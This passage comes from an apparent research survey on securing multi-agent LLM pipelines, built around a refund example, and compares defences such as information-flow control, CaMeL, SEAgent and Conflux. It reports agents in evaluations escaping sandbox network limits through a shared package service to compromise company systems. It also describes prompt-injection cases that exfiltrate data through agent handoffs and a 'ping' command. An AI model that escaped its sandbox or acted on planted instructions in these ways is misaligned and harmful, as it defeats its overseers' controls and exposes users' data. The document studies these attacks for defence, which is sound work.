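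A second experiment varied how the agents were connected. With no attacker and LangGraph as the framework, the forbidden value reached an agent that the larger layout had added in 35.3% of scenarios for a star of seven agents and 49.9% for a hierarchy of seven. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure hardly changed, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. Adding agents therefore mostly changed who received the value. (Another of the paper's measures is hard to reconcile with these. It puts the share of scenarios in which the value reached an unauthorised recipient at 84% or more, although by the paper's definitions those scenarios should all be among the 60.6% to 62.8%.)

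AutoGen did better than LangGraph in this experiment, and the reason matters for narrower handoffs. In the hierarchy, some of the added agents could get the value only through another agent. AutoGen exposed the value to an added agent in 34.0% of runs where at least one added agent was a single step away, and in 2.8% of runs where all of them were further away. LangGraph's rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest this is because AutoGen agents have to repeat a value in each message to pass it along, while LangGraph keeps it in shared state that later agents can read, but they don't rule out other causes. A leftover rule would presumably last longer in shared state too.

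Agents also disclosed the value far more often when asked to confirm something, in 25.9% of such turns compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. Asking the policy agent to justify each decision may similarly lead it to disclose its rules, but the study didn't test that.

### A filter that adapts to the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that detects confidential values, decides whether the receiving agent may have them, and changes any it may not. It replaces an account number with another number in the same format and a name with a pseudonym, and it uses a model to rewrite sensitive prose. If none of these works, the filter deletes the value.

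They tuned the filter on 80 scenarios and tested it on the other 405 in six layouts. In these runs, agents should have been denied a value 34,581 times and given one 303 times:

| Filter | Forbidden values that got through | Authorised values that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, an open-source filter for personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Deletes every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
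| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 0.0% in the first row is odd, since a system without a filter should deliver every authorised value. It may reflect how the researchers scored that condition, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the last column. Another reason is that all 303 authorised values come from only 10 scenarios.

Adapting to the recipient seems to have mattered less than the headline result suggests. When the researchers replaced that step with a fixed list of fields that any agent could receive, all the authorised values got through, along with 29.81% of the forbidden ones, only 0.56 percentage points more than with adaptation. The large advantage over deleting everything comes mainly from having any list of permitted fields. Adapting to the recipient would matter more in a system where many fields suit one agent but not another, which describes the refund pipeline fairly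 well.

The detector missed the value in 95.5% of the 10,116 remaining leaks, and no better rule about recipients would have caught these. Values that have to be recognized by their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, got through 55.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% for values with a fixed format.

The effect on useful content is less clear. A model judged how much of the meaning survived in a sample of 120 messages, scoring RECONS at 83.5% and deletion at 99.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram don't conclude that deletion is more useful, because text with a gap can still read well, while a changed number looks like a change in meaning. They didn't measure whether the agents could still complete their tasks. They cite two very different figures from the AgentLeak work for how much deletion reduces task success, 4.7 points in one place and 30 to 65 points in another.

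Replacing a value with a different one in the same format can also create a new schema mismatch. Suppose the filter wrongly classifies order numbers as hidden from the payment agent and changes 00417 to 83126. The record still passes the schema check, and the payment agent looks up somebody else's order. If the filter had deleted the number instead, it would have caused an error that someone could investigate.

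### Does a filter for secrets also remove instructions?

RECONS would probably leave the policy agent's rule in place. Its detector looks for confidential values such as names, account numbers and amounts, not for instructions. It might flag the 5000 in "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation", but changing the number would still leave a rule about confirmation. If the filter rewrote the whole sentence, the new version might still contain the rule. For example, "Small refunds can go ahead without review" reveals no figure but is arguably worse as an instruction.

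The developer could list the whole rule as confidential, but the filter would then have to detect it by its meaning, and it most often misses values that depend on meaning. The boundary checks in Wang's cascade experiment come closer to what is needed because they covered instructions and preferences as well as facts, but Wang had planted that content deliberately.

A filter for leftover prompt text could use a copy of the text it is looking for, which a filter for attacks doesn't have. The shop has the policy agent's system prompt and can compare every outgoing message with it. Sun and colleagues scored *PerspectiveGap* in much the same way, using short distinctive phrases to find misplaced fragments. Such a filter would catch the threshold when the policy agent copies it word for word, but would probably miss a loose paraphrase. It would also need exceptions for rules that the policy agent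 is supposed to pass on. None of the studies described here tested such a filter.

### Training models on more levels

Most models learn only a few message roles. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on five levels of priority. From highest to lowest, these are the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data such as tool output. The training covered conflicts between all ten pairs of levels.

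Markers around each piece of text show its level. Software reads the markers and adds a learned signal for that level to every token, so the model doesn't have to remember which marker came last. About 10,000 examples teach the model to recognise the levels. Another 8,700 or so each give it a prompt with two replies, one that follows the higher level and one that wrongly follows the lower. The training then minimises this loss:

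L = −log σ(β·Δr − δ)

Here Δr is how far the model has shifted towards the right reply and away from the wrong one, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin δ is what distinguishes this method. It sets how clearly the model must separate the two replies, and depends on which levels are in conflict:

δ(i, j) = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The levels run from 0 (highest priority) to 4 (lowest), and level i should override level j when they conflict. The margin is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with the platform's policies and 0.3 when it conflicts with a user's message, so the model gets a stronger push to avoid the more serious violation.

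Bolliger and Jäger report that this version followed the hierarchy more often than one trained without margins and refused harmless requests half as often, though the result comes from one small model. They describe the choice between five levels and three as a trade-off between generality and specialisation.

Models seem to need separate training to handle more levels. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, while the later GPT-5.4 passed only 39.4% of their tasks with up to 12 levels. The tests also differ in other ways. In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of levels from 6 to 12, along with the number of conflicts, but kept the number of rules the model had to follow the same. Scores fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model.

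Finer levels would suit a pipeline because the harness could mark the amount in the policy agent's record as part of a request and the notes field as data. This would remove the leftover rule's authority without affecting the payment request.

None of this helps if the harness assigns the wrong level. The model in Bolliger and Jäger's system gets the level from the markers, so if the harness marks a stranger's text as a user's message, the text gets a user's authority. Training can't teach the model to tell the difference, because its input is the same as if the user had written the text. He et al. make the same point about existing roles, where a model that follows a relabeled instruction is correctly obeying the hierarchy given in its input. In one of their tests, an automatic reviewer recognised an action as high-risk but still allowed it because the history appeared to show the user's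 approval.

### Which of these would have stopped the $4,950 refund?

In that run, the payment agent read 4950 cents as dollars, and the policy agent's leftover sentence persuaded it not to ask a person. None of the defences here corrects the unit. They could stop the payment only by getting the agent to ask after all:

| Defence | Effect on the leftover sentence | Does the agent ask a person about $4,950? |
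|---|---|---|
| A tag that names the policy agent | the sentence stays, with a true label | unlikely |
| A fresh system prompt for the payment agent | none, since the sentence arrives in the record | no |
| No notes field in the payment agent's record | removes it | probably |
| A filter for secrets | leaves the rule, perhaps with a different number | probably not |
| A model trained on more levels | ranks it below the $100 rule | if it notices the conflict |

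Leaving out the notes field is the most reliable of the five, and the shop loses almost nothing if it keeps the notes in a log for its staff. But the record still contains the policy agent's mark that the refund needs no confirmation. To be sure that the payment agent asks for confirmation, the developer would have to state in that agent's own prompt that the mark doesn't override the $100 rule.

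Even then, a person has to notice that the amount is $4,950 when the customer asked for $49.50. None of the five defences helps if the payment agent understands the amount correctly but enters 4950 in the tool's dollar field.

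## What can be enforced outside the model?

Ordinary code outside the model can stop the $4,950 payment. The shop could move the $100 rule out of the payment agent's system prompt and into code that runs before the payment tool. That code would check the amount in the tool call and hold anything above $100 until a person approved it. It would hold the $4,950 payment whether the model misinterpreted the amount, followed the leftover sentence, or interpreted the amount correctly but still entered 4950 in the dollar field.

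Some errors still get through. A refund of $1 or less becomes a payment of at most $100, which the code doesn't hold, and a hurried employee may approve $4,950 without looking at the order. But text in a notes field can't change the rule, because the code never reads it.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should design the whole agent on the assumption that the model can't be trusted, just as an operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs. A reference monitor, software that allows or rejects each action according to a written policy, stands between the model and whatever the model could affect. The policy applies whether a forbidden action results from an injected instruction, a leftover one or a mistake. A more robust model still helps, but security can't depend on the model's robustness.

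The monitor protects only the routes that pass through it. The paper's example is an incident at OpenAI, where agents in internal evaluations ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. The agents used a shared service for fetching software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restrictions covered direct connections but not this indirect one. A shop could make the same mistake by checking its payment tool but not a second tool that issues store credit.

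A fixed rule such as "a person approves everything above $100" is easy to enforce, because the code only has to check a number. But shops want exceptions, and the refund supervisor might waive approval for a regular customer. The code then has to distinguish a real waiver from a sentence that resembles one, so it has to check where the waiver came from.

### Following a value back to its sources

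Information-flow control is a long-established technique in which software attaches security labels to data and updates them as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, apply it to agents. One kind of label records who could have written a value, and another records who may read it. When software combines two values x and y, the result inherits the restrictions of both:

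writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the refund desk and the warehouse may read one document, and the refund desk and the accountants may read another. Only the refund desk may then read a summary of both. Many systems use a simpler version of this rule with two levels, trusted and untrusted, where a single untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

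Language models make this harder because software can't tell which part of the input shaped a given word of the output. The safe assumption is that all of it did, so the output gets the combined label of everything in the context. In the refund pipeline, the labels for writers would develop like this:

1. The email has one writer, the customer.
2. The intake agent's model reads the email together with its own system prompt, which the developer wrote. Its record gets the label {customer, developer}.
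3. The policy agent's model reads that record and its own prompt. Everything it writes, including the leftover sentence in the notes field, gets the label {customer, developer}.
4. The payment agent's model reads the new record and proposes to pay $4,950 without approval. The proposal gets the same label.
5. Before the tool runs, the check looks for a waiver whose only writer is the refund supervisor. It finds none, so the payment waits for a person.

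A sentence left over from the policy agent's prompt has no authority to change the payment agent's confirmation rule, because the supervisor didn't write it. The check therefore doesn't need to determine whether the sentence persuaded the model.

Even if the shop also lets the developer grant waivers, the leftover sentence fails the check, because the policy agent had read the customer's record and the customer therefore counts as a possible writer of its output. A real delegation sent through the same field would fail for the same reason. The developer would have to put the exception directly into the payment tool's policy, where no customer's text can reach it.

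The labels can also block legitimate work. Costa and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows an action with consequences only if every input that led to it is trusted. In a simple agent, one untrusted email makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. Every refund starts with a customer's email, so the shop could never issue one under this policy.

### Planning without reading the data

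Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep untrusted data away from the model that makes the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

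*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program. For a refund, the program might fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and, if it is above 100, ask a person before paying. A special interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value depends on, and checks each tool call against any policies the developer has written.

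A customer who emails "skip the confirmation" can't remove that step, because the planning model has already written the program without seeing the email. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

Costa and colleagues' FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents, for example to send a colleague a message containing three emails. The policy can then require that the recipient come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message.

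Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o than a simple agent under the same kind of enforcement, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a simple agent, and attacks succeeded again. Hiding data therefore helps agents complete more tasks under strict policies, but the policies are still needed to stop attacks.

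An attacker can still change the data that CaMeL's fixed plan uses, as Ji and colleagues showed in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give front-door access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID for the guest, and the quarantined model extracted that ID instead. The plan ran exactly as written and gave the wrong person access. CaMeL's policies on tool arguments are meant to stop this kind of attack, but someone has to write a policy that can recognise the daughter's ID.

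### What happens to the guarantee at a handoff?

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator that delegates work, one that queries a database, and one that sends notifications. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to email the same data to an outside address. All three agents used GPT-5.2, with no additional policies on tool arguments.

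The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data, and neither changed its program. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats requests from the orchestrator as a user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that was untrusted on one side of a handoff becomes trusted on the other. This form of role relabelling occurs even though each agent enforces its own rules correctly.

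They also prove that the problem is not limited to one setup. In any hierarchy of at least two agents where some tool returns untrusted data, some request lets that data shape a later agent's plan, provided that a user can ask an agent to pass one tool's output to another tool or agent. That ability is about the minimum one would expect of such a system.

One proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into two channels. One carries an instruction for the receiving agent's planning model. The other carries variables that the planning model can refer to by name but whose values it never receives. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their provenance when they pass to the next agent.

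The team rebuilt AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The attacks succeeded this often:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

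Most of the improvement came from running CaMeL in each agent. The two small percentages in the middle column amount to about nine successful attacks, all by boundary laundering. The benchmark wasn't designed to exploit that weakness, so this count is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any protection, but that probably also reflects how weak the attacks are, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immunity.

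The loss in useful work was much larger than these differences. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four other agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the total loss was about 14 points, which suggests the loss shrinks as models get better at writing programs for data they can't see.

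If an orchestrator ran the refund pipeline under multi-CaMeL and called the policy and payment agents as tools, the policy agent's record would be tool output, which the orchestrator could pass on only as variables. The sentence "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation" would therefore never reach the payment agent's planning model.

Multi-CaMeL stops outside text from becoming an instruction, but it doesn't check whether a trusted instruction went to the right agent. The orchestrator's own prompt counts as trusted, so if the orchestrator's model copies one of its own rules into an instruction, the interpreter won't block it. The models in *PerspectiveGap* often made this kind of mistake when they wrote prompts for other agents.

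### SEAgent: rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, lets models read untrusted text and controls what can happen afterwards. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets limits that the agents can't relax. While a request runs, SEAgent builds a graph of every user, agent, tool and document database involved, with an arrow for each flow of information between them. Before each tool call, a decision engine checks the graph against a list of rules.

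The rules use labels that someone has assigned in advance. A tool's labels show what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much damage it could do, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. Agents and databases have similar labels for trust. To guard against confused deputies, for example, one rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low", however many trusted agents are in between.

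SEAgent applies the most specific matching rule to allow the call, block it or ask the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, they succeeded 7% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and again never against SEAgent. The attacks in both benchmarks were instructions planted in tool results and documents. For confused deputies, Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark and tested a case study, in which a search agent with a malicious prompt asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the unlocking.

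SEAgent blocked little legitimate work in the main test. It raised two false alarms (5.13%) on tasks with three or more tools, and none on tasks with one or two. Both times, an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would stop the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also give an attacker a way in.

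In another single-agent test, SEAgent's memory component selected which parts of the earlier conversation to show the model. Average accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. The multi-agent test of usefulness enforced no policies because another model simulated the tools, so it can't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block between agents.

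One of SEAgent's standard rules would stop every payment in the refund pipeline. It blocks any path from unfiltered external content, such as a customer's email, to a tool that takes an action of moderate or high sensitivity, such as a payment. The shop could change the rule to ask an employee for approval instead, but the prompt would include an option to always allow the pattern, which adds a permanent exception for that exact path. If an employee chooses this option after a correct $30 refund, the $4,950 payment will follow the same path and go through, unless the exception also limits the amount.

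### Conflux: rules about people

Conflux, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, tracks principals instead of paths. It records who wrote each piece of information that an agent reads. Immediately before an action takes effect, Conflux identifies everyone whose information reached the action or its important arguments, and checks their permissions in the organisation's existing access-control system. The action goes ahead only if all of them currently have permission. If Conflux can't establish who wrote an input, it blocks the action.

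In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event, which she has permission to do. If the agent has also read a document written by an outsider, Conflux counts the outsider as an influence on the event. The outsider lacks permission to create it, so Conflux blocks the event without anyone having to determine whether the document contained an attack.

If the shop required consent for payments above $100, Conflux would check for a record of that consent. The leftover sentence saying that no confirmation is needed wouldn't count, because it doesn't show that anyone consented. Conflux also uses its own records to determine who caused an action, and ignores the model's explanation.

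The main result is a proof that no action escalates privilege under the paper's definition, provided that five assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the system correctly records every input that influences the model. For example, the guarantee no longer applies if a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only the employee as its author.

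How carefully the system records authors also determines how much honest work it blocks. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt applied three ways of recording influence to 351 constructed cases. In 208 of these, an agent could complete the task safely, and 48 were open to attack:

| Who counts as an influence | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
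| Everyone who might have written an input | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Verified authors only | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The cautious method blocked 35 safe tasks, or about one in six, because it counted an average of 8.6 people per case when only about three had contributed. With accurate records, it blocked no safe tasks. The cases are symbolic and involved no language model, so the table shows what the rule does when the records are right, but not how an agent would handle a refusal. Conflux's runs on AgentDojo only read data and never attempted an action that the rule could block. The evidence for Conflux is therefore a proof and a set of constructed examples, while SEAgent has benchmark results but no comparable proof.

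Under Conflux, an agent that reads an outsider's document can no longer create Ava's event, but it can create the event first and read the document safely afterwards. A planner could complete more tasks by ordering steps this way. That wouldn't help the payment agent, which needs the customer's amount before it can pay anything.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Conflux lets influence reduce an action's authority but never increase it. The same idea can apply to delegation. Let Gₖ be the set of actions that a grant permits after k handoffs. Each agent may pass on the grant as it is or narrow it:

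Gₖ₊₁ ⊆ Gₖ

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say such a grant should state who issued it, who may use it, and which operation, resource and argument it covers. It can expire, the issuer can revoke it, and it may be limited to a single use.

In the refund pipeline, the shop's order system could issue a grant when a customer writes in, allowing one payment to that customer, up to the cost of the order. The intake agent, which has no payment tool, passes the grant on. The policy agent can lower the limit or withhold the grant, but can't raise the limit. The payment tool accepts a payment only with a valid grant. If the order cost $49.50, the tool rejects a payment of $4,950. It also rejects a second payment, because the first has used up the grant. The grant works like Hardy's capabilities in that the right to act comes with the request.

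The order system has to set the limit. If the intake agent's model filled it in as 4950, the grant would lack a unit, just as the record does. The arrangement is also untested with real agents. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt checked their delegation rules on small formal models, but the running version of Conflux rejects all delegation.

### Typed requests between separated agents

A developer can also separate the agent that reads untrusted text from the software that acts. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds many recent designs moving in this direction under different names. In one strict version, the agent has read-only access and can produce only requests from a fixed list, each with typed fields. A separate job, which needn't contain a language model, checks each request and carries it out.

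The policy agent could be limited to answering "approve", "ask a person" or "reject" for each refund, with no notes field where a leftover sentence could appear. A payment job would look up the order, apply the $100 rule and pay. In Google's repository, the agent that sorted incoming proposals could have been limited to choosing labels from a fixed list, so it couldn't write a command to another agent. If it also had to write comments, the job could post them from an account that can't start anything.

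FIDES has a formal version of this idea. It ranks types by how much information they can carry:

true/false ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

The planning model can ask an isolated model a question about untrusted data and fix the type of the answer in advance. A policy may then let a true/false answer influence an important action but block free text from doing so, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction.

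A single true/false value can still do a lot of harm if it controls an important decision. For example, an email that misleads the isolated model can flip the value that determines whether a refund needs a person's approval. A fixed format prevents the customer from inventing a new action, but it doesn't make the choice among the permitted ones correct. Identifiers have a similar problem, since the attacker's ID in the smart home would have passed any check on its format.

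### Text that the task needs, and policies that are wrong

Some tasks require the planning model to read untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The model can't know which tools to use until it reads the list. In the shop, an isolated model could check each email for conditions such as "refund only if the parcel is still missing on Friday", but only if someone had thought to include that check.

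Information-flow systems allow controlled exceptions called endorsements, which let selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. For instance, the shop could let a customer's text delay a refund but never raise its amount or remove an approval. That exception is fairly safe because a misused delay does the shop little harm, but letting the same text speed up a payment would bring back the original problem.

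A policy can also be enforced correctly and still fail because it was badly written. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its policy overlooked "ping", which tests whether another computer responds, and allowed it. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file, and the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

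Good policies are harder to write for agents because their tasks change from one request to the next. A phone app does roughly the same things every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. For an agent, someone has to turn a sentence such as "don't share sensitive data" into rules that software can apply, and the sentence doesn't define what is sensitive. A language model could write the rules but might get them wrong, and no reliable method exists to prove that they match the sentence. Human approval is a limited backup, since employees who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests.

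### Labels that spread to everything

If a model's output inherits every label in its context, labels accumulate with each handoff. A refund record might soon list the customer, the developer, the warehouse and a parcel company as possible writers, although only the customer and the intake agent affected the amount. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Once every value carries every label, a policy can't use labels to tell values apart, so it either blocks everything or allows everything.

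Existing systems limit the spread in different ways. FIDES keeps restrictive data in variables so that it doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. SEAgent clears its graph after each request and restores only the history the next request needs. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so it can have a less restrictive label.

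*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much each source influenced an output. These would be more practical, but the shop would have to decide how much influence a stranger may have on a payment.

### Agents run by different organisations

The shop can label its own agents' messages because it controls the harness. When a parcel company's agent reports that a package is lost, the shop can't see what that agent read. If a customer wrote "my parcel is lost" and the company's agent repeated it, the shop sees only the company as the message's author.

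A digital signature proves that the message came from the company, but not that it is true or that nobody outside the company shaped it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a harder case, in which an attacker controls a relay between agents. The relay forwards one honest message and suppresses another that contradicts it. Every message that arrives has the right author, but the attacker has influenced the decision without appearing in any record.

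Conflux assumes everyone has been correctly identified, and its proof doesn't model agents that delegate to one another. Multi-CaMeL needs an interpreter that enforces its rules on both sides of a handoff. None of these systems has been shown to work between organisations that don't trust each other's software. Until one has, the shop can treat the parcel company's reports as untrusted data, accept them only in a fixed format, and decide for itself which refunds they may influence.

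### Why provenance misses the unit error

A provenance label records the customer and the developer as the writers of the amount 4950, and both are entitled to influence the refund. The label is the same whether the payment agent reads the number as cents or as dollars, so a check that looks only at sources cannot distinguish a correct payment of $49.50 from a mistaken one of $4,950.

Hiding the number from the planning model could even remove a chance to notice the mistake. Under CaMeL, the model writes a program that moves the amount from one tool to another but never sees the amount itself, so it can't flag $4,950 as too much for a small order. But the model needs to know in advance what each tool returns, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of return formats before their agents could work reasonably well. The model can include the conversion in its program if the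 developer describes the value as "amount in cents", but it probably won't if the description is only "integer".

The approval rule and the order system's grant do stop the payment, because they check the amount. Both would work without a record of where the amount came from.
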